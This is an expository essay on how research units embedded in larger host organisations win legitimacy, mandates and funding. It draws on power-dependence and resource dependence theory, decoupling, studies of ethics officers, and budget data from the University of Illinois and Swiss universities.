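# How research units inside larger organisations win legitimacy and keep their funding

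## What an embedded research unit is and what it needs from its host

An embedded research unit is a group whose job is research or evaluation inside an organisation with a different main purpose. That organisation is its host. Hospital systems, universities, government departments and manufacturers have all kept such units, some for decades, to answer questions such as whether a new treatment pathway shortens hospital stays or whether a material will survive ten years of use. Companies that build artificial intelligence now use such units to test their own models.

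Researchers in an embedded unit can see data and meet colleagues that an outsider might wait months to reach. In return, they accept that the host decides their budget and jobs, and often what they may publish. The main things to find out about any such unit are therefore what the host controls that the unit needs, and how that control affects the work.

### The embedded researcher and the embedded unit

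Published definitions mostly describe individual researchers rather than units. *The role of embedded research in quality improvement* (Vindrola-Padros, Pape and colleagues, 2016) reviews 17 articles from health care, education and other fields. It starts from a definition credited to the education researchers McGinity and Salokangas, in which embedded researchers work inside a host organisation as staff while keeping an affiliation with an academic institution. Their main purpose is to carry out research, whereas "knowledge brokers" connect practitioners with knowledge.

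McGinity and Salokangas's wording is looser. It covers teams as well as individuals, and it requires an explicit research role and some form of staff status or membership, but not two affiliations at once. Five of the 17 articles did not discuss a double affiliation, and one described researchers who had no academic post during their placement. *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings* calls both versions of the definition ambiguous, because neither settles whether advising on methods or interpreting other people's studies counts as embedded research. It seems best, then, to treat the academic tie as common and valuable, because it gives a researcher a professional home outside the host, but not as essential. A unit is embedded if its job is research and it belongs to an organisation that exists for another purpose.

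An ordinary department, by contrast, carries out part of the host's main business or keeps it running, and managers usually know what good work from it looks like. A contractor may do the same research as an embedded unit, but it has other clients and works under an agreement for a defined piece of work. An independent institute can survive the loss of a funder and has its own board, bank account and legal identity. An embedded unit normally has none of these, so the host signs its contracts and employs its people. According to *Transforming mental health systems*, outside researchers look for findings that generalise, while embedded ones look for answers their organisation can use quickly and give at least 70% of their time to its needs. That figure comes from one model of embedded work in health care, and an industrial laboratory with a long-range brief may spend far less of its time on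 immediate requests.

Even a university, which already does research as part of its own business, can host an embedded unit, because it teaches and hires mainly through departments. The University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, which has run large surveys since the 1940s, sits beside those departments. In government, *Embedding Researchers into Local Government Public Health Teams* describes a scheme in which England's National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funding agency, placed researchers in 23 local-authority public health settings. The first two started in 2020 and most of the others in spring 2021. The local authorities were the hosts, and the funding agency served as the research affiliation. In business, the copier maker Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center in 1970 to do computing and physics research far from its product divisions.

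### Dependence and power

The usual account of what a host can make a unit do comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he argued that power belongs to a relation rather than to a person or group, and that it comes from the other party's dependence. One party depends more on another when it has invested more in goals that the other can help or hinder, and less when it can easily reach those goals elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of going elsewhere. Emerson wrote of direct and inverse proportion but left the exact function to be settled by experiment, so his proposition gives only the direction of each effect.

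Applied to a host and its unit, his two equations read:

- power of the host over the unit = dependence of the unit on the host
- power of the unit over the host = dependence of the host on the unit

The host's power advantage is the difference between how much the unit depends on the host and how much the host depends on the unit. Both can be high at once. For example, a company may be unable to get a product approved without its testing laboratory, while the laboratory has nobody else to work for.

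Emerson defined power as the resistance that one party *could* overcome in the other, so it shows only when the stronger party demands something the weaker would rather refuse. If a host has never blocked a unit's report, the unit may be independent, or it may never have written a report the host wanted to block. An observer cannot tell which from the record alone. Emerson also described "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that compliance hurts less, while the imbalance of power stays the same. In a research unit, staff could gradually come to see the host's preferred questions as the interesting ones, without anyone having censored them.

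Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, built a theory of whole organisations on this base. The theory is known as resource dependence, meaning the power one party has over another because it controls something the other needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list Pfeffer and Salancik's three determinants of this power: how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over who gets it and for what use, and how few alternatives there are. Jaquette illustrates discretion with electricity, which every organisation needs but the power company cannot simply refuse to sell. A research unit whose budget line rests on a statute is in a similar position, because its money still comes from the host but the host's managers cannot withhold it at will.

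A resource's importance also has two parts, its share of all inputs and its criticality. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses that a resource may be a tiny part of total cost and still be critical, if the organisation cannot function without it. For many research units, data are such a resource.

Pfeffer and Salancik reported that the larger the share of an Israeli firm's sales that went to the government, the more return its managers would give up to invest in a development area the government favoured. Among American defence contractors, those more dependent on government replied more positively to women seeking employment. Both results fit the theory, but both are correlations. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, are more critical of Pfeffer and Salancik's work on mergers and shared board members, which relied on averages for whole industries.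 A pattern among industries need not hold for the firms in them. None of this evidence concerns research units directly, though measurements among the departments of a single university come closer.

### What the host controls

A business that depends too heavily on one supplier can find a second supplier, form an alliance, offer the supplier a seat on the board, or merge with it. Davis and Cobb list these remedies from least to most constraining. Few of them are open to an embedded unit, because it is already part of its host. Its options depend on which resource it needs from the host.

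| What the host controls | What the unit needs it for | Where else the unit could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Money, above all core funding (money for general work, tied to no single project) | Work that no client has ordered, and salaries between projects | Grants, contracts and gifts, if the host allows them |
| Posts | Hiring, promotion and renewal of contracts | Secondments or joint appointments with a university |
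| Space | Desks, laboratories, computers, daily contact with colleagues | Rented premises, at the price of distance |
| Data and access | Records, systems to test, people to interview | Usually nowhere |
| Permission to raise funds | Any outside income | Nowhere |
| Permission to publish | Scrutiny by outsiders, and credit in the researchers' own profession | Nowhere, unless a law or written agreement grants it in advance |

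Permission to raise funds deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it determines what alternatives, in Emerson's sense, a unit has to its host's money. A host that pays only a fifth of a unit's costs but must approve every application for the rest controls far more than a fifth of its funding. Data and access may cost the host almost nothing to give, so a manager can withdraw them without the decision coming up in any budget debate.

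An embedded researcher's money and access can come from different organisations. *The role of embedded public health researchers in local government* was written by five researchers who all worked inside local government, some paid by a research body and others by a local authority or another public body. Outside funding leaves the host's other controls over the research in place. The studies that Vindrola-Padros and colleagues collected contain several examples of such controls. A sociologist who did fieldwork in California's prisons reported depending on the prison system in ways that could shape both the choice of research and its release. Two researchers who served as temporary officials at the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds science, had excellent access to its internal workings but faced possible limits on what they could disseminate. An Australian study of researchers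 employed in education warned that the host may restrict the sharing of findings if it owns the intellectual property. These are mostly researchers' reflections on their own placements, so they show that hosts have such controls but give little evidence of how often hosts use them.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

A host keeps supplying money and access only while enough people in it think the unit is proper and worth having. Organisation theorists call this shared judgement legitimacy, and *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of it. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, when people judge the unit useful to them. Moral legitimacy rests on their belief that it is right to have the unit. A unit has cognitive legitimacy when it makes such obvious sense that nobody thinks to question it, just as few people in a large company ask why it has an accounts department.

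A unit can have one of these kinds of legitimacy and lack another. A hospital's analysis team that forecasts waiting times has plenty of pragmatic legitimacy among managers, who plan their week around the forecasts. Nurses who believe the team exists to find posts to cut may think it improper, and better forecasts will not change their minds. A university centre for the study of research misconduct might be in the opposite position. Most of the faculty would agree that a university ought to have one, but no dean needs anything from it in a given week, and when the budget shrinks there may be nobody willing to argue for it. Neither unit has cognitive legitimacy, because people still discuss whether to have them.

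In their review *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016), Deephouse, Bundy, Suchman and colleagues add compliance with rules and regulations as a fourth criterion. They also distinguish organisations that people accept without thinking from those that somebody has recently examined and found proper. They consider the second group less secure, because an examination means that somebody was still questioning their legitimacy. A research unit that must justify itself every few years always remains in that group, however well it does.

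The same review gathers evidence that legitimacy affects survival. Endorsements and links with other organisations raised survival rates among non-profits in Toronto, and managerial and technical legitimacy lowered the exit rate of US hospitals. These organisations are free-standing, so the comparison with an embedded unit is inexact. A non-profit that falls out of favour with one funder can look for another, but the host that judges an embedded unit also funds and houses it, so an unfavourable judgement can affect everything in the table above.

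### Decoupling

A research unit can also give its host legitimacy, whether or not anybody acts on the results. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many of their offices and programmes, including research and development, because outsiders expect them to. Once a profession of researchers exists, organisations come under growing pressure to have a unit of their own. Outsiders' expectations often conflict with what the daily work requires. Organisations commonly respond by decoupling, which means they keep the formal structure but make practical decisions separately from it. They also avoid inspecting either too closely, because inspection would expose the gap between them.

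A decoupled research unit appears on the organisation chart and in the annual report, and its budget may be safe, but it has no part in the decisions it exists to inform. Research is easy to decouple because, according to Meyer and Rowan, its output is hard to appraise, so neither the unit's supporters nor its critics can easily show whether it makes a difference.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. The people involved may act in good faith, and professionals gain room to work when managers leave them alone. A decoupled unit can do honest and even excellent research, but it lacks influence, which is a serious loss for a unit whose job is to catch the host's mistakes. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations of this kind try to minimise evaluation by their own managers as much as by outsiders. They remarked that US federal authorities usually evaluated the programmes they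 only partly controlled and did not evaluate those they fully controlled. Their paper supports these claims with illustrations but no measurements. If they were right, a unit that evaluates its own host will meet resistance even where nobody has anything particular to hide.

### Useful and separate

Emerson listed four changes that balance an unequal relationship, and a research unit can attempt all of them. It can want less from its host, find other sources for what it wants, make the host value what it provides more, or become the only place where the host can get it. The first two make the unit more separate and the last two make it more useful, but the two efforts compete for the same working hours and often for the same reputation.

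A research unit is better protected when its host finds it useful. One of Pfeffer and Salancik's main hypotheses is that the sub-units best able to cope with an organisation's critical problems gain power within it. Nienhüser gives the example of a legal department, which might gain power when the law changes sharply. A unit that spends its year on the host's urgent problems will have defenders at budget time, but it will have less work to show anyone else, and outsiders will reasonably ask whether a group so close to management would report bad news about it. Pfeffer and Salancik also argue that an organisation that gives in to one demand makes further demands more likely, because others conclude that pressure works. Outsiders may trust a unit with its own grants and agenda more readily, but the host's finance director may not see what purpose it serves.

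An embedded unit has to be useful enough that its host keeps it and independent enough that other people believe its findings. Colleagues notice its usefulness every week, but its independence shows only on the rare occasion when it finds something the host would prefer not to hear. If the unit waits until then to negotiate its right to publish, it does so when its bargaining position is weakest.

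## Getting a mandate and a place in the organisation

A unit's founding, when somebody senior wants it to exist, is usually the best time to settle its right to publish and most other terms it will later want. The founders must decide what problem the unit will work on, who will sponsor it (protect it and argue for its budget), what its charter will say, whom it will report to and where its people will sit. They often leave some of this open. Marshall, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising the impact of health services research on the organisation and delivery*, found that some embedded research schemes in UK health care had followed a careful plan from the start, but many more had worked out their aims and structure as they went along.

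### The host's problem

A unit starts more easily if it addresses a problem that the host's managers already worry about. The Kent Research Partnership, which ran from 2021 to 2025, began with a problem that worried researchers more than managers. England's National Institute for Health and Care Research wanted more research in adult social care, and paid the University of Kent and Kent County Council to build the capacity for it. For *Facilitators and challenges to implementing a researcher-in-residence model to build research capacity*, Smith, Charles and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people in the partnership after 32 months. Four were current or former "researchers in residence" and the others were on the team that managed the scheme.

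The council's main business was arranging and providing care, and research came second. One operational manager refused to let a researcher work with a team. Several practitioners withdrew from research fellowships because their managers would not or could not release them. The partnership had money for replacements, but there was nobody to hire. The researchers gave out hand gel and pens with torches on the end to remind people they were there, but one still complained that nobody knew who they were. Smith and colleagues recommend presenting research as a way to improve services, which a council already wants to do.

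Smith and colleagues belonged to the partnership, as did all the interviewees, and they concede that their account may be too academic. A social worker with a full caseload might have described the same events differently.

### Officers hired to satisfy outsiders

More evidence on what happens to people hired for outsiders' sake comes from ethics and compliance officers, who try to make sure that their colleagues obey the law and behave ethically. Treviño and colleagues (2014), in *Legitimating the legitimate*, studied how these officers gain acceptance. They used grounded theory, which means that they built an explanation from what people told them rather than starting with a hypothesis. They interviewed 40 officers, according to Diepenbrock (2017), in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*, a university news report.

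Most of the ethics officers had their jobs because the organisation needed to answer outside challenges to its legitimacy. Once in the job, they faced major challenges to their own legitimacy from colleagues. Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, told Diepenbrock that business leaders tend to assume they don't hire crooks, and so see little reason to worry about misconduct. She added that when an ethics officer does the job well, nothing happens, which makes the spending hard to justify.

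Treviño and colleagues call the officers' response "legitimacy work". Some officers avoided the word "ethics" and spoke of integrity or business principles. Others reported figures, such as the number of staff trained or calls to the ethics hotline. Den Nieuwenboer admitted that these figures are ambiguous, since more calls could mean that the programme is working or that there is more misconduct. Officers also tried to build rapport with colleagues who might otherwise become opponents (Hernández-Cuadra, 2024, summarising the study in *Ethics and Compliance Programs in a Changing Business Paradigm*).

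Treviño and colleagues propose an explanation with three parts: the challenges, the tactics and the facilitating conditions that may reduce the challenges. They recommended that companies improve these conditions, and Hernández-Cuadra's research suggests what that could involve. She had worked in compliance for almost twenty years, and between December 2020 and June 2022 she interviewed 20 officers, nearly all of them in post, about the obstacles they met in companies based in Spain. She traced the obstacles to the people involved, the design of the programme and the company's internal situation. Some boards, for example, had no time on their agendas for ethics. In her own career she had seen an executive's personal assistant complete the executive's compulsory online training. Employees who notice such things will draw conclusions about how seriously to take the programme. On this evidence,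 a company that wants its officers to succeed should at least give them resources, some independence and regular opportunities to speak to its leaders, and its senior people should follow the same rules as everyone else.

Both studies rely on what the officers said about their colleagues' opinions. Neither asked the colleagues.

How far the findings apply to a research unit depends on how its work affects the people around it. Officers impose expectations on others, and den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues found in *Growth through ethical identity work* that co-workers see them as a threat and that the officers feel threatened in return. A hospital team that forecasts waiting times should have much less of this trouble, but a unit that tests the host's products, and whose results could delay a launch, may have just as much. Such a unit also shares the officers' difficulty in proving success,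 because its best result may be that an accident doesn't happen.

Ethics staff in technology companies are closer to a research unit than compliance officers are, and they report similar problems. Some of their colleagues regard them as a compliance function or an annoyance, according to Data & Society's *Ethics Owners*. In the companies that *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) covers, managers rewarded frequent new products, the results of ethics work were hard to quantify, and staff who spoke up about possible harms took considerable personal risks. Neither ethics staff nor compliance officers are mainly researchers. Still, studies of several occupations have now found that outside demand for a post does not produce acceptance inside the organisation, and founders of a research unit would be rash to assume that theirs will be an exception.

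### Sponsors and founding proposals

Most people in a host organisation will never study a new unit closely enough to form their own opinion of it. Research that Hernández-Cuadra reviews suggests that they instead judge a practice by whether a recognised authority or their peers seem to approve. A sponsor whom colleagues respect can therefore help a unit considerably just by supporting it in public. In Kent, the university's researchers noticed that senior managers paid more attention to people of higher rank, and they themselves were neither professors nor heads of the project.

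At some universities, researchers who want a centre must first persuade a senior official to propose it. The University of Kansas' *University Research Centers and Institutes (Designation of)*, in force since 2008, lets the Vice Chancellor for Research, the Provost (the chief academic officer) or a dean propose a university-wide research centre. The UCSC Office of Research's *Organized Research Unit Procedures* let faculty members at the University of California, Santa Cruz, write the proposal themselves, but require them to send it through every dean whose staff, space or equipment the unit would use, so the people most likely to object see it early.

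| What the founders must show | UCSC Office of Research | University of Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Added value | What the unit would add, why the existing campus structure cannot achieve it, and how it compares with similar units elsewhere | A record of supporting research across at least two schools or colleges, and a national reputation or clear potential for one |
| Organisation | Faculty who have agreed in writing to take part, projected staff numbers and a research plan | An effective administrative and reporting structure |
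| Funding base | Budget estimates for the first year and the five after it, expected sources, and a statement of the money and space the university commits | A sustainable funding base, already demonstrated |
| Route to approval | The Vice Chancellor for Research consults committees of the Academic Senate, and the Chancellor decides | An ad hoc panel advises the Vice Chancellor for Research, who makes a recommendation to the Provost |

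Santa Cruz asks mainly for a plan, while Kansas requires a group to survive on other support until it has a record to show. Once a centre is recognised at Kansas, the Vice Chancellor typically gives it continuing financial support and a higher return, 6%, from the overhead payments on its research grants.

At Santa Cruz, actual or potential outside money cannot be the sole basis for proposing, approving or continuing a unit. The university must also commit enough space and funding for the unit's mission. This rule makes it harder for administrators to approve a unit merely because a grant is available, and then find that nobody on campus wants it when the grant ends. It also gives the university an investment of its own to protect, which, on Emerson's account, should make it depend a little more on the unit.

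Neither university requires a founding proposal to cover data access or permission to publish. Professors can normally publish without permission, so the omission probably does little harm at a university. But a company or ministry that copied either university's proposal form would leave out the terms its research unit most needs in writing.

### How much the charter should fix

A charter sets out a unit's purpose, powers, reporting line and term. It is harder to decide how closely the charter should define the work, partly because embedded research takes many forms. In a 2021 study from the same project as Marshall and colleagues' report, Vicky Ward and four colleagues tried to establish what such schemes consist of. They did so because, as Ward explains in *Embedding researchers in service organisations*, people kept asking whether embedded research worked but had no clear picture of what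 it was.

The project identified 90 possible schemes and kept 45. In these, the host's staff saw the newcomers as researchers, the work was meant to produce knowledge directly relevant to the host, and the researchers spent significant periods on site. Ward and her colleagues gathered documents on all 45 and held 17 interviews in 12 of them, then tested their analysis in a workshop with embedded researchers and managers. They found no single model. They did find ten features on which every scheme has to make a choice:

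- **Intent:** the outcomes it aims for, and the power relations around it.
- **Structure:** its scale, who takes part, how close the researchers are to the setting, and how they can belong to both research and practice.
- **Process:** the researchers' activities, skills and role towards colleagues, and the way the scheme monitors itself and learns.

The list is useful to anyone drafting a charter, but it does not show which choices are best. Ward and her colleagues found their schemes partly through Twitter and their own networks, so the sample may not be typical.

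The evidence on how broadly to define the job seems mixed. Marshall and colleagues followed four schemes for 12 months, with 46 formal interviews, and found that loosely bounded roles usually gave researchers more scope to produce knowledge jointly with the host's staff. In Kent, too, broad job descriptions let the researchers attend meetings at short notice and design training around what staff needed. But uncertainty about their job also slowed the researchers down at first, and many council staff assumed that the researchers would carry out research to order. The title "Researcher in Residence" encouraged this mistake. The council's own employee in the scheme, who did not consider herself a researcher, began to introduce herself as a "Research Facilitator". The council later adopted that title and made her post permanent.

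A charter can reconcile these findings if it states the unit's purpose and which requests it will turn down, but leaves the researchers free to choose their methods. The Kent case also shows the risk of winning acceptance by changing a name, much as the ethics officers did when they avoided the word "ethics". The new title described the job better and probably helped the post survive, but the council now had a permanent facilitator instead of a permanent researcher.

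The length of the first term matters as well. Reviewers at the EPPI Centre, which collects evidence for public policy, describe embedded research as a staged process that begins with the researcher becoming embedded. The studies they reviewed contained early changes, such as a new process for ethical approval or a journal club. They saw no change in the culture of a whole organisation, which they attributed to small schemes and short follow-up. Marshall and colleagues also found that most schemes struggled to define or demonstrate success. A unit with a two-year term may therefore have only small early changes to show at its first renewal decision, unless its charter sets out in advance what it should have achieved by then.

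### Reporting lines, contracts and desks

A director who reports to a senior officer of the host is harder for individual departments to pressure, but depends heavily on that officer. At Kansas, directors of university centres report directly to the Vice Chancellor for Research, who can remove them at will. They keep a position in their home department, with less teaching, so a director who loses the post presumably still has a job as a professor. The head of a company's research unit rarely has a similar job to return to.

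Which senior officer a unit reports to also matters. Hernández-Cuadra describes a conflict of interest when one person is both ethics officer and company lawyer, because lawyers are trained to protect the organisation from legal trouble and may be poorly placed to deal with ethical problems. A similar conflict would arise if a unit that tests products reported to the executive responsible for launching them.

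The employment contract can also tie a researcher to an organisation other than the host. About half of the 45 British schemes used university contracts, around a quarter used National Health Service contracts, and only about 10% used joint appointments. In Kent, the university employed the holders of one full-time post inside the council, the council employed the holders of a matching post inside the university, and all of them had honorary contracts with the other organisation.

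The people in the partnership thought this double arrangement gave them legitimacy and access on both sides. The university's researchers called their council colleague "our scout on the ground". She attended discussions that they could not, and they realised how much they had been missing only when she told them what she had heard. This suggests that an honorary contract alone gives researchers little access. The colleague on the council's payroll did more, and the head of the university side said that its researchers would have found their job harder without her.

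The plan for shared offices only partly worked. The council's employee became a regular presence in the university department. But after the pandemic, the council encouraged its staff to keep working from home, replaced its specialist teams with local ones and moved them to shared desks. The university's researchers had no team to sit with and did most of their work online, where they formed relationships slowly.

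Research has not yet established how much sitting together matters. The project behind Ward's study included only schemes whose researchers spent significant time on site, so it can't be used to compare them with other schemes. Of the 229 studies in *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings*, 105 offered only reflection or description, and just six had quasi-experimental designs, which compare groups without assigning people to them at random. Marshall and colleagues concluded that it is not yet clear whether embedded research always delivers its possible benefits, or what it would cost.

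### Statute, executive decision and custom

A unit's mandate can rest on a law, an executive's decision or custom. Different people create each kind of mandate, so each carries different risks for the unit.

Some laws reward an organisation for having a certain function but do not require it. Spain made organisations criminally liable in 2010, and a reform in 2015 let them escape or reduce that liability if they could prove they had adequate controls against crime. Hernández-Cuadra reports that most sectors began to set up compliance programmes straight after the reform. A Spanish company could still close its programme, but it would lose a possible defence in court, which gives the compliance officer a strong argument at budget time.

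An officer with a legal mandate may also have allies outside the organisation. Griffith (2020) argues in *Agency, Authority, and Compliance* that compliance officers and regulators benefit each other, and that regulators can use this relationship to extend their authority beyond what statutes give them. A research unit backed by a regulator or legislature might gain similar protection, but it would then have to serve that body's agenda as well as its own organisation's.

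Managers cannot repeal a law, and legislatures usually take a long time to do so. But if the law requires a unit to exist without fixing its budget, staff or access, managers can still weaken it. They can also keep its work separate from their decisions, which Hernández-Cuadra warns may happen to programmes that companies adopt only in response to outside pressure. A statutory mandate therefore helps a unit most when the law also specifies the unit's resources and powers.

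A unit can get a mandate more quickly from an executive, but it can also lose it more quickly. The Chancellor at Santa Cruz makes the final decision on founding or closing a unit, although a campus review must come before a closure. The phase-out normally ends within one full year after the academic year of the decision, so a unit told in October could have more than a year and a half to finish its contracts, and one told in May little more than a year. The Kansas policy sets no such period. In a company, where an executive may not have to consult anyone, a unit could lose its mandate the week its sponsor leaves. If the unit has a written charter with a fixed term and a notice period, the successor can still end the mandate but must do so openly, and the unit has time to look for support.

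A mandate based on custom takes the longest to build. According to Bentley University's *A Conversation with Kallman Executive Fellows*, American defence contractors had to choose after a major scandal between strict government oversight and a credible promise to govern themselves. They chose to govern themselves and appointed the first ethics officers to keep that promise. More contractors joined, other industries copied them, and ethics officers became a profession. In *Key Challenges for CECOs*, Cherepanova (2018) instead traces the role to regulatory initiatives, including the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991. The two accounts are compatible because the contractors acted under the threat of regulation. Together they show how a mandate can begin with executives' decisions, gain support from official rules and eventually become customary in large companies.

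A customary mandate comes close to cognitive legitimacy, since nobody thinks to question it. But it exists mainly in people's memories and habits, so it can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. In Kent, staff turnover meant that the researchers kept losing contact with people who had shown an interest and had to explain themselves again. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes similar damage from frequent reorganisations in technology companies, where ethics staff lost their working relationships and their access to organisational knowledge. A unit that relies on custom should therefore ask for a written charter in a quiet year, while the people who remember why the host wanted the unit are still there to sign it.

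## Choosing who pays

A charter can protect a unit's purpose, but it doesn't fund the unit. Most units combine core funding, internal charging (billing other parts of the host for work they order), outside grants and gifts. Every payer expects something in return, so a director who favours one source is also choosing whose requests the unit will find hard to refuse.

### What each payer can ask for

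| Source | What it pays for best | What the payer can ask for | How the money usually stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core funding | General work, new methods, salaries between projects | Help with whatever worries the host that year | The host cuts the annual budget |
| Internal charging | Tests, analyses and advice for one department | A say in the question, the deadline and the form of the report | The department orders less |
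| Outside grants | A defined project and its junior staff | The work promised in the application, with regular reports | The grant reaches its end date |
| Gifts and endowment | Whatever the donor specified, sometimes a senior post | A purpose agreed before the gift, and continuing attention if the donor may give again | The donor loses interest, though income from an endowment can continue indefinitely |

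Core funding gives researchers the most day-to-day freedom, because nobody has commissioned the study they are working on. It also tends to come with the fewest written terms, so the host organisation can ask for almost anything in return.

Internal charging lets a unit show a sceptical finance director that somebody in the host values its work. But departments have little reason to order studies they expect to embarrass them. A division that pays for a test of its own product also has an interest in the result, and research on auditors has found that changing who pays them can change what they report.

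A unit that seeks more outside grants to depend less on its host may end up needing more from it. Lepori, Wise and colleagues, in *The dynamics of university units as a multi-level process*, explain that in European universities grants mostly pay for junior researchers and direct research costs, while the university's own money pays for professors, facilities and general running costs. Funders add a percentage for overheads, but it is usually too low to cover the full cost of a project, so the university makes up the difference.

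An endowment is invested capital whose income pays for the work. Of all funding sources, it leaves a unit least dependent on a continuing funder, because nobody has to renew it. The donor has most influence before making the gift, when the two sides agree on its purpose. But the host organisation normally holds an embedded unit's capital and may control how the unit spends the income.

### Power and budgets at the University of Illinois

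Pfeffer and Salancik came closest to measuring how outside money affects a unit's standing inside its host organisation. They studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois a few years before their book on resource dependence, and published two articles. In *Organizational decision making as a political process* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1974), they asked whether powerful departments got larger budgets. In *The bases and use of power in organizational decision making* (Salancik and Pfeffer, 1974), they asked where the power came from. *Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action* (Bell, 1985) reproduces many of the figures from both articles.

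Pfeffer and Salancik measured departments' power in two ways. They asked each department head to rate the power of every department, including the head's own, on an eight-point scale, and defined power as the ability to bring decisions closer to what the department wanted. They also used the records of 13 university committees to count each department's seats, both in total and on particular bodies such as the budget committee and the research board, which gave out some of the university's research money. The two measures agreed fairly well. The heads' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with seats on the research board and 0.61 with seats on all the committees (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation).

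The next table gives the correlations between these measures and what each department contributed to the university. A department may spend restricted funds only on a stated purpose, and Salancik and Pfeffer used them to measure outside grants and contracts.

| Department's contribution | Heads' ratings of power | Seats on the research board | Seats on all 13 committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faculty paid from restricted funds | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
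| Share of restricted funds received | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| National rank | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Number of graduate students | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Undergraduate teaching | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Salancik and Pfeffer reported that a department's power was most closely associated with its ability to obtain outside grants and contracts, followed closely by its prestige and the size of its graduate programme. Yet when department heads ranked seven things a department could contribute by value, they put grants fourth, behind graduate students, prestige and undergraduates. Although undergraduates ranked third, the departments that taught the most of them had hardly more power than the rest.

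Pfeffer and Salancik looked at each department's share of the general budget, which administrators could allocate fairly freely, over 13 years. After allowing for teaching load, national rank and number of faculty, they found that more powerful departments still got larger shares. Teaching load also affected a department's share, but the more powerful the department was, the less closely its budget followed its teaching load and student demand from year to year.

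Salancik and Pfeffer argued that departments use power most for resources that are both scarce and important. They found a correlation of 0.90 between a department's seats on the research board and its allocation of graduate fellowships, which department heads considered the scarcest and most important resource. For summer faculty fellowships, which mattered much less to the heads, the correlation was 0.31. The 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Bell points out that the board itself made allocation decisions and that fellowships went with them. Its members may simply have favoured their own departments. The heads' ratings of power offer a more independent test. Their correlation with graduate fellowships was 0.58, which fell to about 0.25 once Salancik and Pfeffer allowed for objective criteria.

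### Whether grants bring power

Salancik and Pfeffer argued that departments gain power by supplying what the university needs. The correlations would look much the same if the influence ran the other way, because a powerful department can get more posts and fellowships, use them to attract strong researchers, and then win more grants. A department might also win both grants and influence because it is excellent.

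Controlling for other factors doesn't fully separate these explanations. Bell suggests that departments with outside money could attract more graduate students, and that powerful departments then persuaded everyone else to treat graduate numbers as a proper basis for budgets. If he is right, some of the apparently neutral criteria already reflected the departments' power.

Later studies, which Bell also reviews, help a little. In 1980 Pfeffer and Moore repeated the work at two campuses of the University of California. They added a measure of how settled each department's field was, based on how concise its dissertations were and how far its required courses had to follow a set order. Departments in more settled fields won more grants, and departments with more grants had more power. A physics department can't make physics a more settled field by gaining influence on campus, so at least some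 of the grants probably had causes outside local politics. But more settled fields also had a direct link to larger budgets, so the field itself might explain part of the pattern. Pfeffer and Moore also assumed in their equations that grants affect power, and did not test whether power affects grants.

Hills and Mahoney (1978) compared how units at the University of Minnesota gained discretionary money in good years and lean years. In good years, a unit's previous budget and workload best predicted how much it gained. In the lean years of 1971 to 1974, an advisory board of outsiders was the strongest positive predictor, while seats on the university senate's committees made no clear difference. Units whose outside grants required larger matching contributions from the university did worse in the lean years. Bell objects that matching contributions measure what the university gives a unit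 rather than what the unit brings in. The criticism is fair, but the result is still a warning to directors that a grant requiring the host to pay part of the cost may look expensive when money is short.

Chaffee's 1981 study of 38 departments at Stanford again found that both power and teaching influenced budgets, though less strongly than at Illinois, but it did not examine grants. Studies have now found the link between power and budgets at several universities, while the evidence that grants bring power comes only from Illinois and the two California campuses. A better test would follow departments whose grants rose or fell for reasons unrelated to their own standing, such as a federal agency closing a programme, but none of these studies did so.

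For a research unit, the Illinois results are encouraging about outside money but less encouraging about how it would fare when budgets are tight. Even a weak department could point to its teaching load when the university divided the budget, but a unit that doesn't teach can't do that.

### Why a good reputation may not bring posts

Researchers who do good work gain a reputation, use it to win money, and spend the money on more work. The sociologists Latour and Woolgar called this a credibility cycle. Lepori and colleagues argue that a university unit also depends on a second, slower cycle, in which the department above it decides where to put professorships. They tested the idea on 20 units in communication sciences at seven Swiss institutions, using data from 2009 to 2013.

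A unit could hire junior researchers with outside money, but in this system only the university could give it a professor. A professor had to endorse most grant applications and give or supervise most teaching. Even a unit with an excellent reputation could therefore keep winning grants only until its professors had no time to supervise more projects.

Departments mostly put professorships where the teaching was. Lepori and colleagues give two reasons. Departments' own money depended largely on education, so teaching posts protected their income. A professorship is also a long commitment, and giving one to a research-oriented unit would make that unit more independent of the department.

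The staffing figures fit this account. The number of professors in a unit correlated at 0.72 with its focus on education and at 0.43 with its focus on research. The number of other staff correlated at 0.82 with its focus on research. Lepori and colleagues measured reputation by citations over five years. Units with more professors had more citations in total but hardly more per professor, so their larger totals seem to reflect their size.

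Two of the units show how hard it is to interpret such a small sample. One unit's citations kept rising while its outside income stayed level, and Lepori and colleagues think it had reached the limit of what its professors could take on. Another gained four professors, while the number of professors didn't change in 13 of the 20 units. It did most of the teaching in its department, which supports the theory, but it also had the most citations of any unit, so we can't tell from its growth alone whether teaching or reputation won it the posts. Lepori and colleagues make no strong causal claims, and five years is a short time to study decisions about professorships.

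In Switzerland, outside money paid for more junior staff but did not seem to bring professorships, whereas in Illinois, departments with more outside money also had more power over the whole budget. One likely reason is that some hosts gain more from a grant than others. Bell mentions that overhead payments from grants gave the powerful Illinois departments something to share with others, whereas a European university often has to subsidise a grant. A director should therefore find out what the host earns or loses on each grant, and what the host's own income depends on, before planning to grow through grants.

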